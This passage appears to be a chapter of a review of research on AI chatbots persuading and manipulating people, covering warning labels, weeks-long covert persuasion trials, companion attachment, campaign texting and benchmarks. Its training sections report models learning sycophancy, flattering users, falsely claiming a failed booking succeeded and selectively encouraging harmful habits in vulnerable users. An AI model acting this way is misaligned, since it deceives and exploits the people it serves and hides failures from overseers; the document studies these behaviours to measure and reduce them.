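Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about chatbots' aims. One group read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Immediately afterwards, they had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their political views. A control group had the conversation without the warning.

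In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. A warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, which combined answers to four questions about housing with a choice of which charity should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change in their views by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Another group also learned which side the chatbot would take, and their views changed by 3.5 points less than the control group's.

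Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and version of the chatbot and then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change in views in the control groups. The two methods weight the topics differently, and neither is clearly the right one for predicting what a warning would do elsewhere.

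The design could also make the warning look less effective than it was. The chatbot argued against anyone who started with a clear opinion, so some of the 8.4 points is probably the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which no warning could prevent. On the other hand, people who have just read that chatbots manipulate may not want to admit that one changed their mind, which would make the warning look more effective. The charity choice partly protects against this, but it was only one of five items in the first experiment.

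Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable benefit beyond the general warning. This comparison can't rule out that knowing the aim helps, because the general warning had already raised the possibility of a hidden aim, and the chatbot's first reply probably revealed its side. To test each kind of knowledge separately, researchers would have to tell one group only that they are talking to an AI, another only the chatbot's goal, and a third only that the chatbot may select its facts.

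That last piece of advice may explain why this warning worked better than others. In the experiments on sponsored books and on a bank's investment advice, people learned only that there was a commercial interest, and the chatbot kept most of its influence. Orchinik and Rand also told people how a biased chatbot might mislead them, which gave them something to look for. But the topics may matter more than the wording, since people who already hold a political opinion have more reason to defend it than people choosing a book or comparing unfamiliar fees.

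### Resistance or better judgment?

In Orchinik and Rand's study, the warning weakened the chatbots' influence but much of it remained, a result between the predictions of the shortcut and information accounts. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, so there is no sign that it specifically exposed emotional tactics. Some participants may have scrutinised the arguments, while others became more stubborn whatever the chatbot said.

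A warning that makes people resist everything a chatbot says would also make them reject corrections of their mistakes. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 among people who read the warning, a non-significant change, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning did not make people sceptical of AI in general. But general trust is a poor measure of discernment, because someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a correct argument in the conversation that follows. The chatbot always argued for one side in both experiments, so they cannot show whether warned participants would have accepted balanced advice or a sound correction of a conspiracy theory.

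The health assistant experiment did not show whether its checking button helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice too. Telling a chatbot to be accurate did have a selective effect, weakening its case for conspiracy theories more than its case against them. To show that a warning can be as selective, researchers would have to randomise both the warning and the quality of the chatbot's advice, then test whether warned people reject more bad advice but no more good advice.

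Participants also read the warning once, immediately before a single conversation. Someone who sees the same text above a chat window every day may soon stop reading it, and a company that wants its chatbot to steer customers has little reason to display it.

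## Trials lasting weeks, and how much exposure people get

Nearly all the experiments described so far lasted minutes, whereas someone who uses a companion app or a work assistant may talk to it every day for years. El-Sayed and colleagues list long-term influence as one reason to worry about chatbots. If they are right, single-conversation experiments understate what a chatbot can do. A few trials lasting four to eight weeks now provide some evidence. One measured political attitudes, and the others mainly measured how attached people became to the chatbot.

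### How long contact could add to influence

Long contact leaves more room for the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request and builds to larger ones. In the experiments on customer feedback and petitions, the steps all came within one conversation. Over weeks, they could be smaller and further apart. A user might let a budgeting chatbot read her bank statements, then suggest transfers, and by the second month make them. She might have refused if it had asked to make transfers on the first day, but now the request goes only slightly beyond what she already allows, and refusing would imply that she had been wrong to agree before.

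People also tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar statements take less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A chatbot could repeat one claim in different words for weeks, and the user might later remember the claim but forget that it always came from the same source.

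Trust may grow too, often for good reasons. A chatbot that has been right about recipes and train times has earned some trust on those subjects, but its user may extend that trust to its advice about investment funds. People who trust a chatbot may also tell it more about themselves, which it can use to persuade them later.

The last route is emotional dependence. Someone who relies on a companion app for comfort might give in to it rather than risk losing that comfort, as people do with a partner. They might also see less of the friends who would have offered a second opinion. Both effects would make the chatbot more influential even if it never used a manipulative cue.

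Time can also work against a chatbot. Users may tire of its manner, notice that it keeps returning to the same point, or hear the other side elsewhere. Opinions also drift back between conversations, which limits how far small shifts can add up. Suppose that each conversation moves a user's opinion by one point, and that a tenth of the accumulated shift fades before the next conversation. After n conversations, the total is

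1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

After thirty conversations, the total is 9.6 points instead of thirty, and it can never exceed ten. Under these assumptions, most of the possible influence occurs within the first month. Years of contact would have much more effect than one month only if the shifts hardly faded, or if later conversations moved people further than early ones, as we would expect if influence grows through trust and dependence.

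### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, a field experiment with 3,160 people and a preregistered analysis plan. One group used a custom chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third did too, and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

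Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

In Kalla's study, participants changed their minds about the policy when a chatbot argued openly. The covert chatbot's small effect therefore can't be explained by saying that nobody would change their mind about that policy.

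The sample was also large enough to rule out a sizeable average effect. With about 1,050 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of the covert chatbot could therefore be zero, and it is unlikely to be much above 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. This rough calculation assumes groups of equal size and ignores dropout, which would widen the margin of error, and adjustment for people's starting views, which would narrow it.

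It is harder to say why the covert chatbot had so little effect, because very different patterns can produce a small average. Covert persuasion might work when the subject comes up, but the subject might rarely come up. If it had come up with only a tenth of participants, and the chatbot had moved each of them as far as the open conversation did, the average would have been about 0.036. The average would also have been tiny if everyone had heard the arguments every week and almost everyone had ignored them, which would mean that covert persuasion hardly works even with regular exposure.

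The difference doesn't matter for predicting how such a chatbot would affect opinion on this policy over two months of ordinary use, because some subjects seldom come up. But it matters a great deal for a companion app whose user talks about her sister every evening, because a chatbot that tried to turn her against her sister would have an opportunity every day.

Staying hidden probably also limited how much the chatbot could argue. Writing several paragraphs about taxation to someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet would reveal its aim. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, a few passing remarks should be much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. In the experiment on sponsored books, a chatbot told to hide its intent also became less persuasive, though it remained far more effective than the one in this trial. That chatbot was helping people make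 the same choice it was meant to influence.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while some covert arguments may have come weeks earlier, so their effects may have partly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half the effect of a single political conversation faded within a month. But fading on that scale would not by itself reduce an effect of 0.36 to 0.034.

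The result is evidence against the fear that a company could substantially shift public opinion on an economic policy in two months by having its general-purpose assistant slip in arguments. It is weaker evidence about other ways that long contact could influence people. The chatbot was not trying to build up commitments or make people emotionally dependent on it. It also argued against what people already thought, whereas sycophantic chatbots reinforce it. And the average for the group with the covert chatbot could hide a large effect on a few people, such as those who discuss politics with a chatbot every night.

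### Assigned minutes and chosen minutes

Other trials have measured how people's feelings towards a chatbot change with daily use. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a final sample of 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with conversations about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything the person liked.

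On average, people used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Individual averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28 minutes a day, and the highest amounts to about 13 hours over the month. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and reported more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. These patterns held after Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's initial scores.

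Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the conversation topic, but people chose how many minutes to spend beyond the daily minimum, and some spent fewer. The pattern therefore does not show that longer use made people lonely. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and also been lonelier by the fourth. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for the breakup. To measure the effect of extra minutes, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

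The same problem affects the comparison between voice and text. Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those in both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group, although this advantage faded among people who used it longer. But the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who used it for six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical users of the expressive voice, which undoes some of the benefit of randomising.

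Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month and people socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. More than 70% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial mostly shows how a small amount of use affects people who had not sought one out.

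Assigning people a fixed amount of chatbot use can also hide harm. Most reports of harm concern people who chose to use a chatbot heavily. If only a few people are prone to dependence and everyone in a trial is asked to talk for five minutes a day, the average effect will be small, even if the same chatbot would harm those few when they were free to use it for hours.

### Making the same model warmer or colder

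In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth instead of comparing people who had chosen different amounts of use. They studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship by joking, expressing feelings, claiming to have had experiences, gradually revealing more about itself and showing an interest in the user's life.

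They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a list of their own, v, which pushes those numbers towards relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

adjusted state = original state + λ × v.

The setting λ controlled how relationship-seeking the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, was. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, at λ = 1 it was warm and relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. λ can be adjusted gradually, and participants can override it less easily than a written instruction. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

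In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to a model in one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The total of 100 to 200 minutes is about the same as in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Half the groups discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the others discussed UK policy. The researchers also randomised whether the model could see the person's earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and returned a month later. 89% of participants completed the main trial and 87% completed the second, so the daily conversations do not seem to have driven many people away.

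The table shows how much higher people rated the relationship-seeking versions than the relationship-avoiding ones on 100-point scales, averaged over the four weeks.

| What people rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
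| Reliance on it, such as acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 |

The appeal of warmth faded quickly. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People gradually came to like the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more. Developers who train a chatbot on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy its warmth a month later. Very strong warmth was also less appealing than moderate warmth.

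By contrast, people showed more attachment over time. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. People in the trial were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future after using a relationship-seeking model. Yet the feeling of being understood declined over the four weeks, fastest with the warm versions, and the conversations had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social wellbeing.

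The comparison with addiction is suggestive, but the evidence that wanting grows over time is weak. Sadness rose with every version, including the cold ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and many people feel a little sad when any routine ends. Warmer versions added only 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, which was barely statistically significant. The evidence that warmth creates attachment, an average difference of six points in sadness, is stronger than the evidence that attachment keeps growing.

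The subject of conversation mattered more than warmth for two of the outcomes. People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and 6.7 points higher on comfort in sharing personal information than people who discussed policy. Both gaps widened over the month, with the gap in comfort growing from 4.2 points to 9.3. This fits the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to confide in it again. Some of the gap in reliance has a simpler explanation, though, because advice about a difficult colleague is easier to act on the next day than a debate about rail policy.

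Fang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their trial, people who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly less dependent than people who chose their own subjects. But the people who chose their own talked for longer, and they may have talked about their feelings too. Kirk and colleagues tested a much sharper contrast, between emotional subjects and policy debates.

People did not find the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful when it could see their earlier conversations, though the theory of growing trust might suggest they would. In *Tailored to you* (2026), another trial of personalised models over time, memory had no significant effect on how creepy people found the chatbot. All these experiments share a weakness, which is that participants can use other chatbots at home. *Tailored to you* offers some reassurance, because adjusting for how often people did so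 did not change which effects of the assigned conditions were significant at the usual 5% threshold.

These trials support the first step in manipulation through dependence, that contact with a warm chatbot makes people attached to it. Testing the second step, that attachment makes people easier to influence, would take a different experiment. Researchers could assign people to a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, then have both give the same advice, some of it bad. If people followed the bad advice more often when it came from the warm chatbot, attachment would have made them more vulnerable. The reliance scores are weak evidence of such an effect, but people may act more often on advice from a chatbot they like without being more likely to follow bad advice.

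### Whether anyone is listening

A chatbot cannot influence people who never talk to it, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that this will limit the effect of persuasive chatbots for the foreseeable future. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Outside an experiment, the chatbot must first get someone's attention, which Simon considers harder than being persuasive, and then shift a view the person may have held for years.

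*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on those people. The paper also reports an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people, in which a chatbot was about as persuasive as human methods and both effects were still detectable five weeks later. The experiment measured only acceptance, because everyone in it had agreed to take part.

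Campaigns that text voters provide figures for the first step. A chatbot sends each voter an opening message and continues the conversation with anyone who replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one vendor, Vector Political, has sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 US election campaign, leading to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2%. If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by ten points on a 100-point scale, roughly the average in the largest political experiments, the average shift across everyone texted would be

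0.012 × 10 = 0.12 points.

Another campaign, for a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 of them (1.7%) led to conversations. The same assumption gives an average shift of 0.17 points.

The ten points are probably too high, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate, which leaves little room for their support to grow. But the 3 million texts may have gone to fewer than 3 million people. If each voter received three texts, the vendor reached a million people, 3.5% of them replied, and the average effect rises to 0.35 points. Even that is far below the results of a paid experiment, in which nearly everyone has the conversation.

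Few people reply, but the vendor told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who do stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be 3,500 to 7,000 people. Most of that hour may be spent waiting for replies, and the vendor has an interest in reporting impressive figures. One woman, who knew she was texting with a "digital assistant", told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. Campaigns can receive full transcripts, so the campaign could read everything she wrote. One supplier also gives campaigns a score from 0 to 100 for how favourable each voter is, and the West Virginia campaign planned to follow up with calls from human volunteers. The calculation above does not include any effect of those calls.

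Covert online campaigns also have trouble reaching people. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed calls reach their first hurdle and expects most small campaigns to fail at it. Before the 2026 midterm elections, three networks of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles.

Chatbots can still compete with other ways of campaigning despite limited exposure, because canvassers and advertisers have to find an audience too. Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. By that estimate, a chatbot saves a campaign about a quarter to a half of the cost of persuading each voter, which is useful but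 far less dramatic than the experimental results might suggest.

### Chatbots that people already use

The usual reply is that people seek out AI companions and assistants. In the year before the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general-purpose chatbots.

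People also ask assistants about politics, though estimates of how many vary with the question asked. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton University centre for technology policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in a Yale study of about 2,500 Americans who use chatbots at least once a week, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. After users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Anthropic's Claude in 40%. The participants knew the study was about chatbots and elections, so they may have asked for advice more often than they otherwise would.

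The Princeton researchers got a very different result when 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts a fixed set of questions just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The Yale participants could explain their priorities and ask which candidate matched them, which probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot that declines to pick a candidate when asked directly may pick one when asked who best fits the user's priorities.

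In the Princeton study, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly (about 0.1 standard deviations) towards the user's own party when its memory was on. The results are preliminary, and they concern the slant of the answers, not their effect on opinions. An assistant that leaned a little towards each user's side for years might harden opinions instead of changing them. Kalla's trial cannot show whether that happens, because its chatbot always disagreed with people.

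Kalla concludes more broadly that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. The evidence mostly supports this for election politics. People in Kalla's trial already used a chatbot for other things, but that didn't mean they would pay attention to its political arguments, and it helped the chatbot very little when it tried to change their views on a policy.

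The conclusion doesn't apply to decisions that people bring to a chatbot themselves. A customer who asks her bank's app where to put her savings has already given the app her attention, on a subject where the bank has something to sell. The bank doesn't need eight weeks of covert remarks, because one conversation at that moment can be enough, as it was in the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

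## Experiments on how training produces manipulative behaviour

The chatbot in Kalla's trial argued covertly because it was instructed to, and most of the chatbots that steered people in the other experiments were also following instructions. A chatbot could also learn to manipulate people without being instructed to, because developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and flattery or false reassurance can win approval.

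### How ratings change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT after the model has learned from examples of good replies. The model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI then updates the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

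A slight preference among raters can have a large effect if training repeats this step many times. Suppose that people show a chatbot their weak business plans. At first it points out the main flaw 90% of the time and praises the plan 10% of the time. People give a thumbs-up to 60% of the frank replies and 80% of the flattering ones. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by the ratio of these approval rates, so after n rounds

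odds of flattery = (10/90) × (80/60)ⁿ.

The chatbot flatters people 13% of the time after one round of training, 66% after ten and 97% after twenty. Nobody asked for flattery, and most people approved of the frank replies too. False reassurance can become more common in the same way. Someone who hears that a lump is harmless feels relieved and may rate the reply before finding out whether it was true.

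A second reward signal can stop flattery from spreading. Suppose an accuracy check passes 90% of the frank replies and 60% of the flattering ones, and training multiplies the first signal's score by the accuracy score. Frank replies then score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and flattering ones 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so flattery becomes rarer. If the developer later gives the accuracy check less weight, flattery can start to spread again.

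*Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises earlier research in which human raters, and models trained on their ratings, often preferred sycophantic replies to truthful corrections. But the text that models train on before anyone rates their replies also contains plenty of polite agreement. How much sycophancy comes from ratings is still in dispute, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests.

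### A model that learned whom to encourage

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop with simulated users in four kinds of conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training had made most of its replies unobjectionable. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

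| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking system fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
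| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to gambling is thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model calls this "a temporary loan" and praises her plan as clever.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. But real people who seek help with an addiction often value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users in the first kind of conversation "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory might store. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the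 model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Invented ratings can illustrate why training favours this split. Suppose most users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 3, while the gameable 2% rate honest advice 3 and encouragement 9. Giving everyone honest advice averages 7.90, and giving everyone encouragement averages 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice averages 8.02, the highest possible. That is only 0.12 points above honest advice for everyone, so a developer who watched only average ratings would hardly notice the change.

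The model also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't call them gullible. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than when the notes used the word "gullible". Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the model more careful. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A model can therefore learn to use any detail that predicts approval, though colour predicted it much more reliably in this test than most real clues would.

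Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. Mixing standard safety examples into each round of training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also used another model, GPT-4o mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. GPT-4o mini often missed this subtler behaviour, so training continued to reward it.

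Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests contained few of the clues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding safety examples improved models' scores on these tests but did not make them much safer for gameable users.

When one of the trained models wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. These justifications may not be evidence of an intention to manipulate, which the definition by Susser and colleagues requires. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply, and training had rewarded the advice whatever the justification.

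The experiment does not show how common such behaviour is, because Williams and colleagues decided how many users were gameable and what those users would reward. They also made the booking system fail every time and made risky choices turn out pleasantly. The models were small by current standards, and the largest, Google's Gemma 2 27B, dates from 2024. The results show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those users. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

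The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation that takes weeks, because most of the conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns did not make the model significantly more harmful. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make longer strategies more effective.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Five months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

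The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

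OpenAI's tests before release had mostly gone well, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of approval.

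OpenAI knows more about the update than anyone else, but it called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't compare versions trained with and without the user ratings, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. It also describes a general shift in behaviour, with no sign that the model targeted vulnerable users the way the model in the simulation by Williams and colleagues did.

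OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in summer 2025 results from the SpiralBench benchmark, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed with users more. Both are now older models, but the difference suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy.

### Training a model to sound warm

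Sycophancy can also increase when developers change only a model's style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five models from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations with more empathy and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each model to imitate the warmer replies, without anyone rating replies during the training.

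The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher on every test, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The increase also depended on what else the user said.

| User's message | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
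|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than the average increase on any of the four tests. The averages are a better guide to the typical effect.

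In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user says that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and asks whether this is true. The original model replies that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replies that the subject is intriguing, that many people believe he escaped, and that declassified American documents support the idea.

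Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced their average increase in error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models still did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, so they had not simply become less capable. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

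People may often soften the truth when they try to sound kind, and models may learn the two habits together from human writing. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on ratings may have taught the models to put warmth before accuracy. Either way, a company that only wants a friendlier chatbot could end up with one that confirms false beliefs, particularly when users are sad. Using a system prompt to make a model warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training.

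In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's approval swayed people's judgments, but a warm tone had no detectable effect. If training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to approve, that training could influence people through what the model says, even if its tone has no effect.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that allows researchers to compare models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts designed to elicit six "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users:

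- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a false sense of friendship to keep the user engaged
- sycophancy
- implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it

Three language models judged the replies of 14 models from 2024 or earlier and found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average. The rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Changes of meaning appeared in 79% of the relevant replies, and sycophancy in only 13%. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so these scores are only of historical interest.

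The average also includes behaviour that doesn't manipulate the user, such as writing misinformation on request, which may harm other people. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% doesn't describe ordinary conversations. Models from the same company had similar rates, which Kran and colleagues attribute partly to similar training. They also conclude that some companies explicitly designed their models to favour their own products, but the models' replies alone cannot show whether a bias was deliberate.

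*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, a benchmark that tests what models do when told to persuade someone. One model receives a goal, such as carrying out a financial scam, and has up to 15 turns to persuade another model, usually GPT-4o. People check whether the first model refuses. If it doesn't, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores its use of 15 unethical tactics, including deception and threats. The benchmark has 472 tasks with unethical goals and 100 with neutral goals.

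Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. This comparison is not quite fair, because each model's tactics were scored only on the tasks it accepted, and a model that refuses most tasks is scored on an unusual selection. Models used more unethical tactics when they stood to gain from success or were under pressure, and they adapted their tactics when they knew the other party's weaknesses. All eight models were released by 2024, so the scores describe older models.

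Tests of sycophancy measure different behaviours. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses one test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it, and another of whether it accepts the user's framing of a personal problem. A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

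Scores can also depend heavily on how a test applies pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises benchmarks for fixing details such as the number of turns and the wording of the user's objection without testing whether they affect the result. In a University of Arizona test of seven older models, reported by Digital Trends, DeepSeek-R1 endorsed false statements in 1% of interactions when the user simply repeated them and in 22.2% when the user argued. Its frequent sarcasm made some replies hard to classify, so even the higher figure is uncertain.

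Newer benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026) test for manipulation over several turns. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported a 1.9% cue rate for Gemini 3 Pro when it was told only to help simulated users decide. This is the closest figure for a more recent model, but their test and DarkBench used different prompts and looked for different behaviours, so the lower rate doesn't show that models have improved.

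### Why simulated users are not enough

Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. A benchmark can measure how often a model tries a tactic, but not whether the tactic works. In their policy studies, more frequent cues did not clearly make the chatbot more effective.

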